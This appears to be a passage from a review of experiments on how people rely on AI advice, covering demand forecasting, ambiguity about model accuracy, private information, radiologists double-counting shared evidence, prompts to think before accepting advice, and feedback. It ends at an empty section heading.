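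In the experiment, demand varied from 50 to 950 for half of the participants and from 450 to 550 for the others. Participants did not know these ranges. Most worked alone for five rounds, with an AI for 30 and alone again for 10, while a control group never had the AI. In each round with the AI, participants chose their own order, then saw the AI's and decided which of the two to use. The AI learned from past sales, and its orders were within about 3% of the best possible by the last five rounds.

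Among the 516 people who had the AI, those with highly variable demand used its order in 48.3% of rounds, and those with steadier demand in 37.5%. At the end, however, people with highly variable demand trusted the AI less (3.82 compared with 4.82 on a scale from 1 to 7). The two groups' trust in AI had been almost equal at the start (4.47 and 4.41).

The five AI groups received different information about the AI. One group saw only its suggested orders. Three others also read why the AI was designed as it was, how it calculated each order step by step, or both. The fifth group saw the AI's total profit beside their own.

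| Information about the AI | Used its order, steady demand | Used its order, variable demand |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 50.1% |
| Why it works as it does | 41.7% | 50.8% |
| How it calculates orders | 29.9% | 46.1% |
| Both explanations | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| Its profit beside the user's | 41.2% | 54.8% |

People who saw both explanations used the AI's order about 9 percentage points less often than people who saw neither. The step-by-step explanation alone lowered use by about 7 points, though the evidence for this effect is weaker (p < 0.10). Participants' comments suggest they used the AI's order less because, once they understood the calculation, they thought they could do it themselves and improve on it. Altintas and colleagues call this computational overconfidence. Participants who thought this were usually wrong, since only 52 of all 609 participants earned more than the AI would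 have.

Showing participants the AI's profit raised their trust at both levels of uncertainty and did not reduce their use of the AI. A running total is better evidence than one day's result because good and bad luck partly cancel out. But the researchers recruited the group that saw the profit four months after the others, so differences between the participants could explain some of the effect.

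### Why the two results differ

One difference is how much people stood to gain from using the AI. In the bread shop, always following it would have increased profits by 27% when demand was highly variable but by only 3% when demand was steady. Managers with steady demand could do nearly as well by themselves. Those with variable demand had much more reason to use the AI, and they may have sensed that their own guesses were poor.

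The AIs also gave different kinds of answers. Participants in Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments were predicting an outcome, so they could easily hope for a perfect answer. The bread-shop AI recommended the order that would earn the most over time, and its users were paid for their total profit. Looking for near-perfect predictions makes less sense when the best order is deliberately above or below expected demand.

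The results also become more alike when use of the bread-shop AI is followed over time. On average, people with variable demand used the AI about 11 percentage points more than the others, but the gap narrowed steeply. On the researchers' fitted trend, it was about 27 points in the first round with the AI, shrank by 1.1 points a round and disappeared by about round 30. By the last round with the AI, people with variable demand were using it slightly less than the others. The trend is a straight line fitted to noisy choices, so the exact round in which the gap closed is uncertain.

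This decline fits the account of diminishing sensitivity. Altintas and colleagues suspect that participants judged the AI by how closely each order matched the next day's demand, although it was designed for long-run profit. Because demand varied, even the best order was usually far off. The decline could also help explain why these participants used the AI more but trusted it less, because the researchers averaged use over all 30 rounds and measured trust at the end, after many disappointing days.

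Noisy outcomes may therefore both encourage and discourage the use of algorithms. People may turn to an aid at first because the task is obviously difficult, then abandon it after seeing it make errors that no forecaster could have avoided.

### When the model's accuracy is unclear

So far, the model's overall accuracy was fixed and measurable. A hospital that buys a new model may not know how accurate it is. Tests elsewhere might have found it right in 65 of 100 cases at one hospital and 95 of 100 at another. This is a range for the model's overall accuracy, whereas the range around a forecast shows where a single outcome may fall.

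If the model's accuracy at the new hospital is equally likely to be 65% or 95%, its next answer has an 80% chance of being right. For a single decision, a doctor should treat it like a model with a known accuracy of 80%. Over many decisions, she can do better by keeping a record of how often it is right. If 7 of its first 20 answers turn out to be wrong, 65% is far more plausible than 95%, and she should rely on the model less.

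People often treat known and unknown chances differently. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. A person wins a prize if she draws red. She has no reason to think the second urn favours either colour, so her chance of winning is the same with both, but many people prefer the first. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. A person who prefers the unknown mixture is ambiguity-loving, and one who has no preference is ambiguity-neutral.

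Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, registered an experiment on whether these attitudes affect how people use an AI. Participants will estimate the calories in three photographed meals, see an AI's estimates and then revise their own. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 15% of the true value. Nguyen plans to tell 125 people that the AI was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases, and another 125 that it was accurate in between 65 and 95 of them, with no more precise figure available. A further 50 people will receive no information about its accuracy.

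The prediction comes from a theory in which people weigh the worst possibility against the best. In simplified form, a person who hears the range treats the AI as if its accuracy were:

α × 65% + (1 − α) × 95%

Here α is the weight on the worst case. An ambiguity-neutral person has an α of 0.5 and acts as if the AI were right 80% of the time. An ambiguity-averse person with an α of 0.7 acts as if it were right 74% of the time, and an ambiguity-loving person with an α of 0.3 acts as if it were right 86% of the time. The range should therefore lower the weight of advice for ambiguity-averse people and raise it for ambiguity-loving ones. These effects could cancel out and leave the average unchanged even if the range affected almost everyone, so Nguyen measures each person's attitude to ambiguity with urn tasks and other choices that involve real money.

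A person might also give the AI less weight because she thinks its true accuracy is probably near 65%, rather than because she dislikes ambiguity. To separate these two reasons, the researchers ask participants for their best guess of the AI's accuracy and the lowest and highest values they think plausible. They also ask whether the statement was clear, because a range that merely confused people would be a poor test.

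No results had appeared by early December 2026, and the experiment was due to run until the end of that month. The registration states that a null result can't rule out the prediction. The experiment has an 85% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, but only a 62% chance if imprecise measures of people's attitudes weaken the measured effect by about a quarter.

The closest completed evidence comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. In *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, Liang (2025) gave people information from sources whose accuracy could be either high or low. In theory, people should have reacted to such a source as they would to one of medium accuracy, but they reacted less, especially to good news. Share prices similarly reacted less to earnings forecasts from analysts with no track record. If people treat AI the same way, they will give too little weight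 to a new model with uncertain test results, even when its expected accuracy matches an established model's.

But an imprecise probability doesn't always put people off. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people a choice between a basket of products chosen by an AI, worth 35 coins, and a standard basket worth 20. Choosing the AI basket brought a risk of having to pay 30 more coins later. Some participants knew that the risk was 30%, and others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. Even at 50%, the expected cost was 15 coins, so the AI basket was worth at least as much as the standard one on average.

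When the extra cost came from a random draw, about half of the people chose the AI, with no significant difference between those told of a known 30% chance and those given a range. When it came from a leak of their personal data, the range seemed to matter. With the known chance, people were about as willing to use the AI as when there was no threat of a leak. With the range, 56% used it when there was no such threat, 42% when the leak would reveal their preferences and 34% when it would reveal their age, gender and income. This suggests that people's response to an unclear risk depends on what they fear could happen, although the risk here was of a leak rather than a wrong answer.

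A single score can also hide how much a model's output would change if it were trained on slightly different data. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on slightly different past data to predict whether a selective US university would admit an applicant. The models were about equally accurate overall, but on a scale from 1 to 10 they scored over 70% of applicants differently. For each of 19,545 real applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw.

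There is no single right answer about whom to admit, so the experiment couldn't measure overreliance, but it could measure whether an arbitrary change in the score changed the decision. Showing officers the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission on average, even when the two models disagreed substantially. A sensible officer would give little weight to a difference that depends only on which model the university happened to use, and the officers' decisions fit this.

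Lee and colleagues interpret the result to mean that officers treated the score as one input among many, alongside essays and recommendation letters. But the result would look much the same if the officers had mostly ignored the scores. Doing so would have protected their decisions from arbitrary differences between the models, but they would also have gained little from any useful information in the scores.

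## Information the person has and the model lacks

Private information is relevant facts that the person has and the model did not receive. For example, the admissions officers in the experiment by Lee and colleagues had recommendation letters and school counsellors' reports that neither model had received.

The strongest reason to keep a person involved in a decision is that they may have information the model lacks. If a doctor and a model both see only a photograph of a spot on a patient's skin, the doctor adds something only when she reads it better, and a more accurate model could remove that advantage. But the patient can also tell the doctor that the spot doubled in size last month, which no model could work out from one photograph.

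Some facts are missing from a model's data because they are too recent, too rare or too expensive to collect. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that training models on patients' medical histories is hard, partly because privacy law requires someone to review the notes by hand. Developers can sometimes add the missing data later, so the person's advantage may not last.

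### Adjusting the model's number

Private information is easy to misuse because a person's forecast mixes it with her mistakes about everything else. Suppose a model forecasts that a shop will sell 100 units on Saturday. Its data don't include a street closure that will cut sales by 30, so the right forecast is 70. The manager knows about the closure but misreads the sales records and thinks the shop sells 90 units on an ordinary Saturday instead of 100. She subtracts 30 and forecasts 60.

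If she averages her forecast with the model's, she gets 80, which is as far from the truth as her own forecast was. If she instead subtracts 30 from the model's forecast to account for the closure, she gets 70, which is correct. Subtracting uses everything she knows about the closure and leaves out her misreading, whereas averaging includes half of each.

The following Saturday, the street is open again and she has no private information.

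| | Model | Manager | Actual sales | Average | Model's number, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street closed | 100 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 |
| Street open | 100 | 90 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

No constant weighting of the two forecasts gives her the right answer on both days, because the model needs a weight of 0.25 when the street is closed and 1 when it is open. Setting the weights from error variances doesn't solve this either, because that method requires both forecasts to be unbiased, and the model's is 30 too high when the street is closed.

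A company that wants to use the manager's knowledge could therefore ask her how far to adjust the algorithm's forecast for information it did not use, rather than ask for her own forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong compare these two questions in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*. They prove in simplified mathematical models that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. In the example, an analyst who receives the manager's forecast of 60 can't tell how much of the gap comes from the closure and how much from her misreading. If she answers "30 lower" instead, the analyst gets only the adjustment for the closure.

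But the adjustment has to be about the right size. If the manager thinks the closure will cost 60 sales when it will cost 30, her adjusted forecast is 40, which is less accurate than the average of the two original forecasts would have been without that mistake. She also needs to know what data the model used. If its forecast of 70 already accounted for the roadworks schedule, subtracting another 30 would count the closure twice.

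### Giving the model the same weight every time

In an online experiment reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong asked participants to predict demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using about the same weights whether or not they had valuable private information. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting and found that it increased prediction error by 20% to 61%.

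Giving the model's forecast the same weight in every case causes opposite mistakes in different cases. The manager who always averages her forecast with the model's predicts 80 instead of 70 when the street is closed, which is too close to the model's forecast, and 95 instead of 100 when the street is open, which is too far from it. A researcher who looked only at her average weight of advice, 0.5, would miss both mistakes.

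In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested feature transparency, which means telling people what data the algorithm uses. This reduced prediction error by 25%, even when the algorithm's workings stayed hidden. The result is more encouraging than most results on explanations, perhaps because a list of inputs answers a narrower question. The manager only needs to know whether the forecast already allows for the closure, not how the model weighs last year's sales.

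A third experiment tried to stop people averaging altogether by encouraging them to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information. This reduced error by 34%. The 25% and 34% reductions come from separate experiments, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of which remedy works better. Both remedies also depend on people recognising which of their information is private. This is easier with a street closure than with a doctor's impression that a patient looks unwell, which may come partly from signs the model has already used.

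### Why shared evidence should change the weights

Suppose a disease affects one in 1,000 patients, and a doctor treats patients for it only if their chance of having it is above 50%. At the bedside, she notices signs that are 40 times as likely in patients with the disease as in others. These signs raise the chance to only about 4%. A model that sees only the laboratory results finds a pattern that is also 40 times as likely with the disease, so it would also estimate the chance at about 4%.

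If the two findings are independent among patients with the disease and among those without it, the doctor can multiply their likelihood ratios. The combination is 1,600 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it, which raises the chance that this patient has the disease to about 62%. The combined evidence is enough to justify treatment, although neither the doctor's evidence nor the model's was enough alone.

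Suppose the model had no laboratory results and based its output on the doctor's notes about the same bedside signs. Its output would then add no information, and the chance of disease would still be about 4%. A doctor who multiplied anyway would reach 62% and treat a patient who almost certainly doesn't have the disease.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of a model's advice to a person in a way that captures this:

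value added by the advice = value of both sources used together − value of the person's information alone

Each value is the largest reduction in expected loss that someone could achieve by using the information perfectly. A mediocre model that draws on different evidence can add more than a very accurate one that mostly repeats what the person knows.

Shared evidence affects numerical forecasts too. If the manager and the model both rely on last year's sales, their errors will be correlated, and the best weight on the model becomes:

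weight on the model = (P² − rPM) ÷ (P² + M² − 2rPM)

P and M are the standard deviations of the person's errors and the model's errors, and r is the correlation between those errors. When r is zero, the formula is the usual rule for independent errors. The table shows the effect of a correlation of 0.5 for a manager whose errors have a standard deviation of 40.

| Model's standard deviation | Best weight, independent errors | Best weight, correlation of 0.5 | Standard deviation of the final answer, correlation of 0.5 |
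|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 35 |
| 60 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 39 |

The correlation shifts weight towards the more accurate forecaster. With the best model, the manager should now ignore her own forecast, because it adds nothing useful to the model's. When the two are equally accurate, the weights stay the same but averaging helps less, since fewer of their errors cancel out.

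### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

Agarwal and colleagues tested the value of information that a model lacks by having 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw a model's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The model had learned from about 224,000 X-rays and used no other information about the patient.

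A patient's medical history can resolve an ambiguous X-ray. A cloudy area in the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient's notes include a persistent cough, it is probably pus from pneumonia. Without a cough, cancer becomes more likely.

The researchers combined three designs. Most of the radiologists (159) assessed a different set of 15 patients under each of the four conditions. Another 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four, in sessions at least two weeks apart. The remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the model and then again with it. For each disease, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

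Many chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers compared these answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. They counted a disease as present if the probability the specialists gave it averaged above 50%. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

Clinical history brought the radiologists' probabilities about 4% closer to the specialists' verdict. This improvement was statistically significant but small, less than 1 percentage point of an average gap of about 22. The specialists had also read the history, so some of the improvement may come from both groups having seen the same notes. The main results held, however, under several other ways of constructing the reference standard.

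The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their own probabilities moved about 18% closer to the model's. A statistical combination of the model's output and the radiologists' own answers would have been more accurate than 86% of radiologists, so using both could have improved accuracy.

The average combines gains and losses that roughly cancelled out. The model helped when it gave a disease a very low probability, and when the radiologist had been unsure. It did harm when the probability it gave was in the middle of the scale, and when the radiologist had been confident that the disease was absent.

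### Counting the X-ray twice

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would not do worse, on average, after seeing an uncertain prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for the mistake by fitting a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs:

odds after seeing the model's output = (strength of the model's evidence)^b × (radiologist's own odds)^d

The strength of the model's evidence is how much more likely its output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who updated correctly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would judge that strength in light of what she had already seen on the X-ray. The researchers compared this with a version in which radiologists judge the strength as if their own reading were unrelated to the model's.

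The version that assumed independence fitted much better than each alternative (p < 0.001 for each), with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The radiologists seem to have given the model too little weight and wrongly treated its reading of the X-ray as independent of their own.

Together, these mistakes can move a person's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a disease is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance at 70%, and the model puts it at 30%. If both judgements rest largely on the same image, she should probably lower hers, because the model is fairly accurate and its estimate is much lower. But 30% is higher than the usual 10%, so if she treats the model's estimate as independent evidence, she will count it in favour of the disease. If she gave it full weight, her own estimate would rise to 90%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated,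 it would rise to about 75%.

The radiologists followed this pattern. When the model's probability was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities with the model than without it, although correct updating would have lowered them on average. The researchers also sorted the cases by what would happen if a radiologist treated the two readings as independent.

| Effect of assuming independence | Share of cases | Change in the gap from the specialists' verdict when radiologists saw the model |
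|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points smaller |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points larger |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points larger |

A lack of information about the model is unlikely to explain this. Participants were told that it used only the X-ray, saw 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test. People apparently don't allow for two readings sharing a source even when they know that they do, perhaps because it is hard to work out how much the readings overlap.

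Still, the evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the assumption of independence from the pattern of the radiologists' answers and did not ask them what they thought. The researchers also had not preregistered this part of the analysis. The radiologists may have used another rule that produces similar answers. One plausible alternative, reporting whichever probability is higher, fitted worse and could not explain why radiologists lowered their probabilities when the model was confident that a disease was absent.

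Whether to show radiologists the model's output depends on which of the two mistakes they make. Agarwal and colleagues prove that seeing the output still helps a radiologist who only gives it too little weight, because her judgement moves in the right direction, though not far enough, but that it can harm the judgement of one who counts shared evidence twice. Given how radiologists behaved, the researchers estimated that a hospital should leave most cases either to the model alone or to a radiologist who has not seen its output.

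Amin and colleagues show in theory how this depends on overlap, the share of the model's information that is redundant given what the person knows. They assume the person treats all of the model's information as new. With low overlap, she benefits from the advice anyway. With moderate overlap, a weak model makes her decisions worse because it adds too little to make up for the old evidence she counts twice. A stronger model adds enough to outweigh the double counting. With high overlap, showing her the advice is never the best arrangement. The radiologists gave the model much less weight than this theory assumes, which would limit both the harm from double counting and the benefit from new information.

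### People who think they know the subject

To use private information well, a person has to judge how much to rely on her own knowledge. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, tested whether seeing a model's probabilities helps with this. Their 201 online participants identified plants and animals in 32 photographs, choosing from six labels each time. They answered first without the AI, then saw the labels ranked by the AI and answered again. About half also saw the AI's probability for each label, with a coloured bar.

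Working alone, participants were right 36% of the time. This rose to 52% when they saw the ranking and 57% when they also saw the probabilities. Always choosing the AI's top label would have made them right 59% of the time. Adding the probabilities did not significantly change average confidence.

Among people who saw only the ranking, those who said they were good at identifying animals were more confident about the animal photographs. Showing the probabilities as well lowered confidence among people who claimed to know a lot and raised it among those who claimed to know little, so that confidence was about the same whatever their claimed knowledge.

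Subramanian and colleagues consider this an improvement, since people who claimed more knowledge were not consistently more accurate. The result is weaker evidence about real experts, because participants rated their own knowledge after finishing the task and few of them are likely to have been botanists or zoologists. If a real expert's confidence fell to the average, she might abandon correct answers.

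The experiment also concerns skill more than private information, since the participants and the AI worked from the same photographs. Accuracy improved mainly on plants, which participants said they knew less about, so the probabilities may have worked by helping people follow the AI rather than contribute their own knowledge.

Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis by Martin (2026) in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more correctly gained more from AI. In an analysis by Yu and colleagues (2024), neither radiologists' experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit. A hospital therefore can't assume that its most senior doctors will know best when to overrule a model.

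### Overruling a model at work

In practice, people sometimes overrule models for good reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Lee and colleagues, found that workers screening calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed an incorrect risk score, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. In a trial of student advising at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) estimated that advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked to target about two thirds of their interventions.

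But an override can reflect prejudice rather than information the model lacks. Albright (2019) studied a reform in Kentucky that gave judges a recommended bail decision based on a risk score. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

The admissions experiment shows how hard it can be to interpret a decision that does not follow the model. The two models gave different scores to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, with an average gap of about 2 points on the 10-point scale. Among these applicants, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −0.2 to 1.1). The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores, and it was close to zero among applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model.

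Even an effect of 1 point could matter, because the university admitted few of these applicants. About 4.0% got in when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. An effect at the upper end of the interval would raise an applicant's chance of admission by about a quarter, so the experiment rules out a large influence but not one that an applicant would care about.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish whether decision-makers exercised sound discretion or made little use of the score. Applicants with higher scores were more likely to get in, but this doesn't show that the scores influenced decisions. The researchers had trained the models to predict the university's admissions decisions, so the scores would have correlated with those decisions even if nobody had seen the scores.

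The officers may also have been right to give the score little weight. The models used grades, essays and activities that the officers could read, so much of each score repeated evidence already in the file. The university intended the scores to help officers decide which applications to read first, not whom to admit. The researchers would have needed a group of applications without scores to find out how much the officers used them.

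## When the advice appears, prompts to think and feedback

An admissions officer who has already seen a model's score can't easily tell what she would have decided without it. One remedy is to make people answer before the aid shows its advice, so that they have an independent judgement to compare it with. A doctor who has written "mole" and then sees "melanoma" has a reason to look at the photograph again. If she sees "melanoma" first, she may look only for signs of it. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for this tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

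But, as in judge–advisor experiments, she may stick to "mole" because she has already said it, even when the model is right. Requiring a first answer could therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

Many public systems show their advice before people record their own judgement. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons use to assess the risk that inmates will reoffend. The system displays an assessment, and officials confirm or change it. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the inmates it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may sometimes have reached the same assessment themselves, but nobody can tell because the system doesn't record their own view.

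### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, started much of the research on this question. They suspected that people form a general habit of following or ignoring the AI and rarely study each recommendation. To interrupt this habit, they borrowed cognitive forcing from medicine, where a step such as a checklist or a pause makes a doctor think at the moment of decision.

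Their 199 online participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI gave suggestions and explained them, but it failed to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to wait 30 seconds, click a button or give their own answer before it appeared. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to remove.

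| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Wait, click or answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, people who had been given prompts still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy over all the meals barely changed. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%, so the prompts seem to have prevented some mistakes and caused others. The three prompts did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that answering before seeing the AI's advice works better than the other two.

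Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off, in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The group averages show little of this. On a scale from 1 to 5, people with prompts found the system more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but they did not trust it (3.72 against 3.91) or like it significantly less. The main evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But that could be because people who caught the AI's mistakes then had good reason to trust it less.

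The prompts may help people who enjoy hard thinking more than others, but the evidence depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy hard thinking chose the best replacement for the right ingredient 11% of the time with prompts and 2% without. For other people, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. But the two groups gained similar amounts on the simpler task of picking the ingredient to remove (21 and 17 percentage points).

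### Six kinds of support after a first answer

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) had 108 participants answer 20 questions about planning meals for diabetes. Participants answered each question three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and again with one of six kinds of support. These were a written explanation, highlights on the picture, confidence levels for the AI and the participant, a request that participants state their own confidence and guess the AI's, questions from the AI about its suggestion, and a chart comparing the AI's past performance with the participant's.

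Giving a first answer before seeing the AI's advice did little to protect people from its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of their 203 correct first answers (46%). When it was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong first answers (42%). They gave way to the AI about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. Their accuracy rose only from about 65% to 68%, although the AI was right about 78% of the time.

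Confidence levels significantly improved accuracy. The paper's abstract and results section differ on which other supports also improved it, and each support was tested on only 18 people. The two supports that required the most reflection, stating one's confidence and considering the AI's questions, did not significantly improve accuracy, and people found both less easy to use and less useful than a written explanation. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment can't show whether that helped.

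### A first answer that increased overreliance

In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 participants used grades, exam records and family background to predict whether each of 15 Portuguese students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the students. To compare the effects of when advice appears, the study showed about half the participants the AI's prediction from the start. The others answered first, then saw the prediction and could change their answer.

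Answering first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%. For example, people who would accept half of the wrong predictions if they saw them immediately would accept about 61% after answering first. The effect was based on only four wrong predictions, but it was statistically significant (p = 0.001). The research on prompts had suggested the opposite effect.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found that answering before seeing an AI's recommendation helped protect people against misleading advice. The experiment randomly assigned 160 trainee teachers to answer before or after seeing the recommendation, and another 80 to work without AI. In each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the recommendations matched an expert panel's choices,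 and the other half contained a teaching error in professional-sounding prose.

With misleading recommendations, trainees who answered before seeing them had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason. With good recommendations, their odds were about 18% lower. This second difference was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a 40% reduction to a 13% increase in the odds.

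Even a small loss of accuracy when the recommendation is good could matter if the AI is usually right. Suppose that people who see the recommendation first are right 40% of the time when it is misleading and 70% of the time when it is good. By Yan's estimates, answering first would change these figures to about 56% and 66%. This would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points if half of the recommendations were misleading, but lower it by about 2 points if only one in ten were.

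### Why the experiments disagree

One likely reason is that people could check the advice in some tasks but not in others. In the meal experiment, a participant could see rice on the plate and notice that the AI had left it out. In one of Yan's scenarios, the misleading recommendation called a quiet pupil disengaged, although the scenario said she took notes and finished her work. Someone who had already studied the scenario would have that evidence in mind. When the task was to predict whether a student would graduate, participants could not confirm the answer from her grades.

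When people can't check the advice, a first attempt may mainly teach them that the case is hard. Spillner and colleagues similarly suggest that participants who had spent time on a first choice became more open to the AI's suggestion. An experiment summarised in *AI Watchdog* (2026) also fits this account. Among 373 people, three prompts to think failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Participants couldn't check these recommendations because violence, like graduation, lies in the future.

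Evidence from pretrial decisions seems to point the other way. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Those who made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. But Spillner and colleagues point out that if the AI is more accurate than people are, answering first could improve their accuracy by making them agree with it more. It could then also increase overreliance.

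Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice does not always matter much. It made no significant difference to final accuracy in the dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read scans with an AI's help. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, which is an improvement only if the AI was wrong in those cases.

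Agudo and colleagues' own experiments show how comparing advice given before a judgement with advice given after it can mislead. Participants judged defendants' guilt from witness statements and saw an AI's assessment either before or after judging. Wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when they came first, but participants who judged first had not yet seen the assessment, so it could not have influenced their judgement. It is more useful to compare what the two groups decided after seeing the assessment.

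### Changing the support as trust changes

A prompt on every case takes time even when the person doesn't need it. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested support that depends on how much the user trusts the AI at that moment. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

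Low and high trust were both associated with mistakes. When doctors' trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 40% at other times. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and reasons why it might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this first with the simulated AI and then with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model that helped 60 people with science questions. The table gives the results for the language model, with error rates only for cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

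| | Same display throughout | Display adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

With the simulated AI, always showing explanations helped less than showing them only when trust was low or high. Doctors became less accurate when they always saw reasons for the AI's answer. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constant explanations expose people to many misleading ones, so they stop trusting explanations in general.

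Simply making people wait 10 seconds after they saw the advice also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing "AI is thinking" for 10 seconds before the advice did not reduce underreliance when trust was low. Users who saw reasons for the AI's answer also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the extra time may account for some of the benefit of those explanations.

Support on one problem can change a person's trust on the next, so the low-trust moments being compared may differ between the two groups in ways the researchers did not randomise. An ordinary aid would also have to estimate trust without asking for a rating after every case. The best of five methods produced estimates that correlated only moderately with people's ratings (r = 0.51), and all five were poor at detecting very low or high trust. If the AI is much more accurate than the user, high trust may be justified,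 and giving her reasons to doubt the AI could make her decisions worse.

### Learning when the aid fails

Srinivasan and Thomason's participants learned the right answer after every problem, but many real users do not. Such feedback can teach a user how accurate she and the aid are, and which kinds of cases each tends to get wrong. A doctor might discover that a model is reliable on sharp photographs but not on blurred ones, and then follow its advice only when the photograph is sharp. An explanation could help her learn this faster by drawing her attention to the feature associated with the model's mistakes.

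Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed 74 earlier studies to see whether feedback made a difference. They measured complementarity as a standardised difference, which is positive when people and AI together did better than either alone.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
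| Studies with explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

The pattern suggests that explanations help mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. The evidence is tentative, because only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback and none of them randomly varied it. The +0.30 estimate comes from 24 results and has a 95% credible interval of −0.18 to 0.48. Studies with feedback may also have used tasks that were, for other reasons, better suited to people and AI working together.

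Most of the experiments gave people little time to learn. The median number of cases was 30, and the typical experiment included no practice. Suppose that a fifth of the photographs a doctor sees are blurred, and the model is wrong on 40% of those. In 30 cases she would see about six blurred photographs, and there is a 23% chance that the model would get no more than one of them wrong, so she could easily miss that it is often wrong on blurred photographs.

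Berger and colleagues note that feedback is less useful when it is late or noisy. In medicine it can also be incomplete. If a doctor accepts a model's prediction of "mole" and sends the patient home without a biopsy, she may never learn that the prediction was wrong. The model would then seem more reliable to her than it is.

### Effects that change with use

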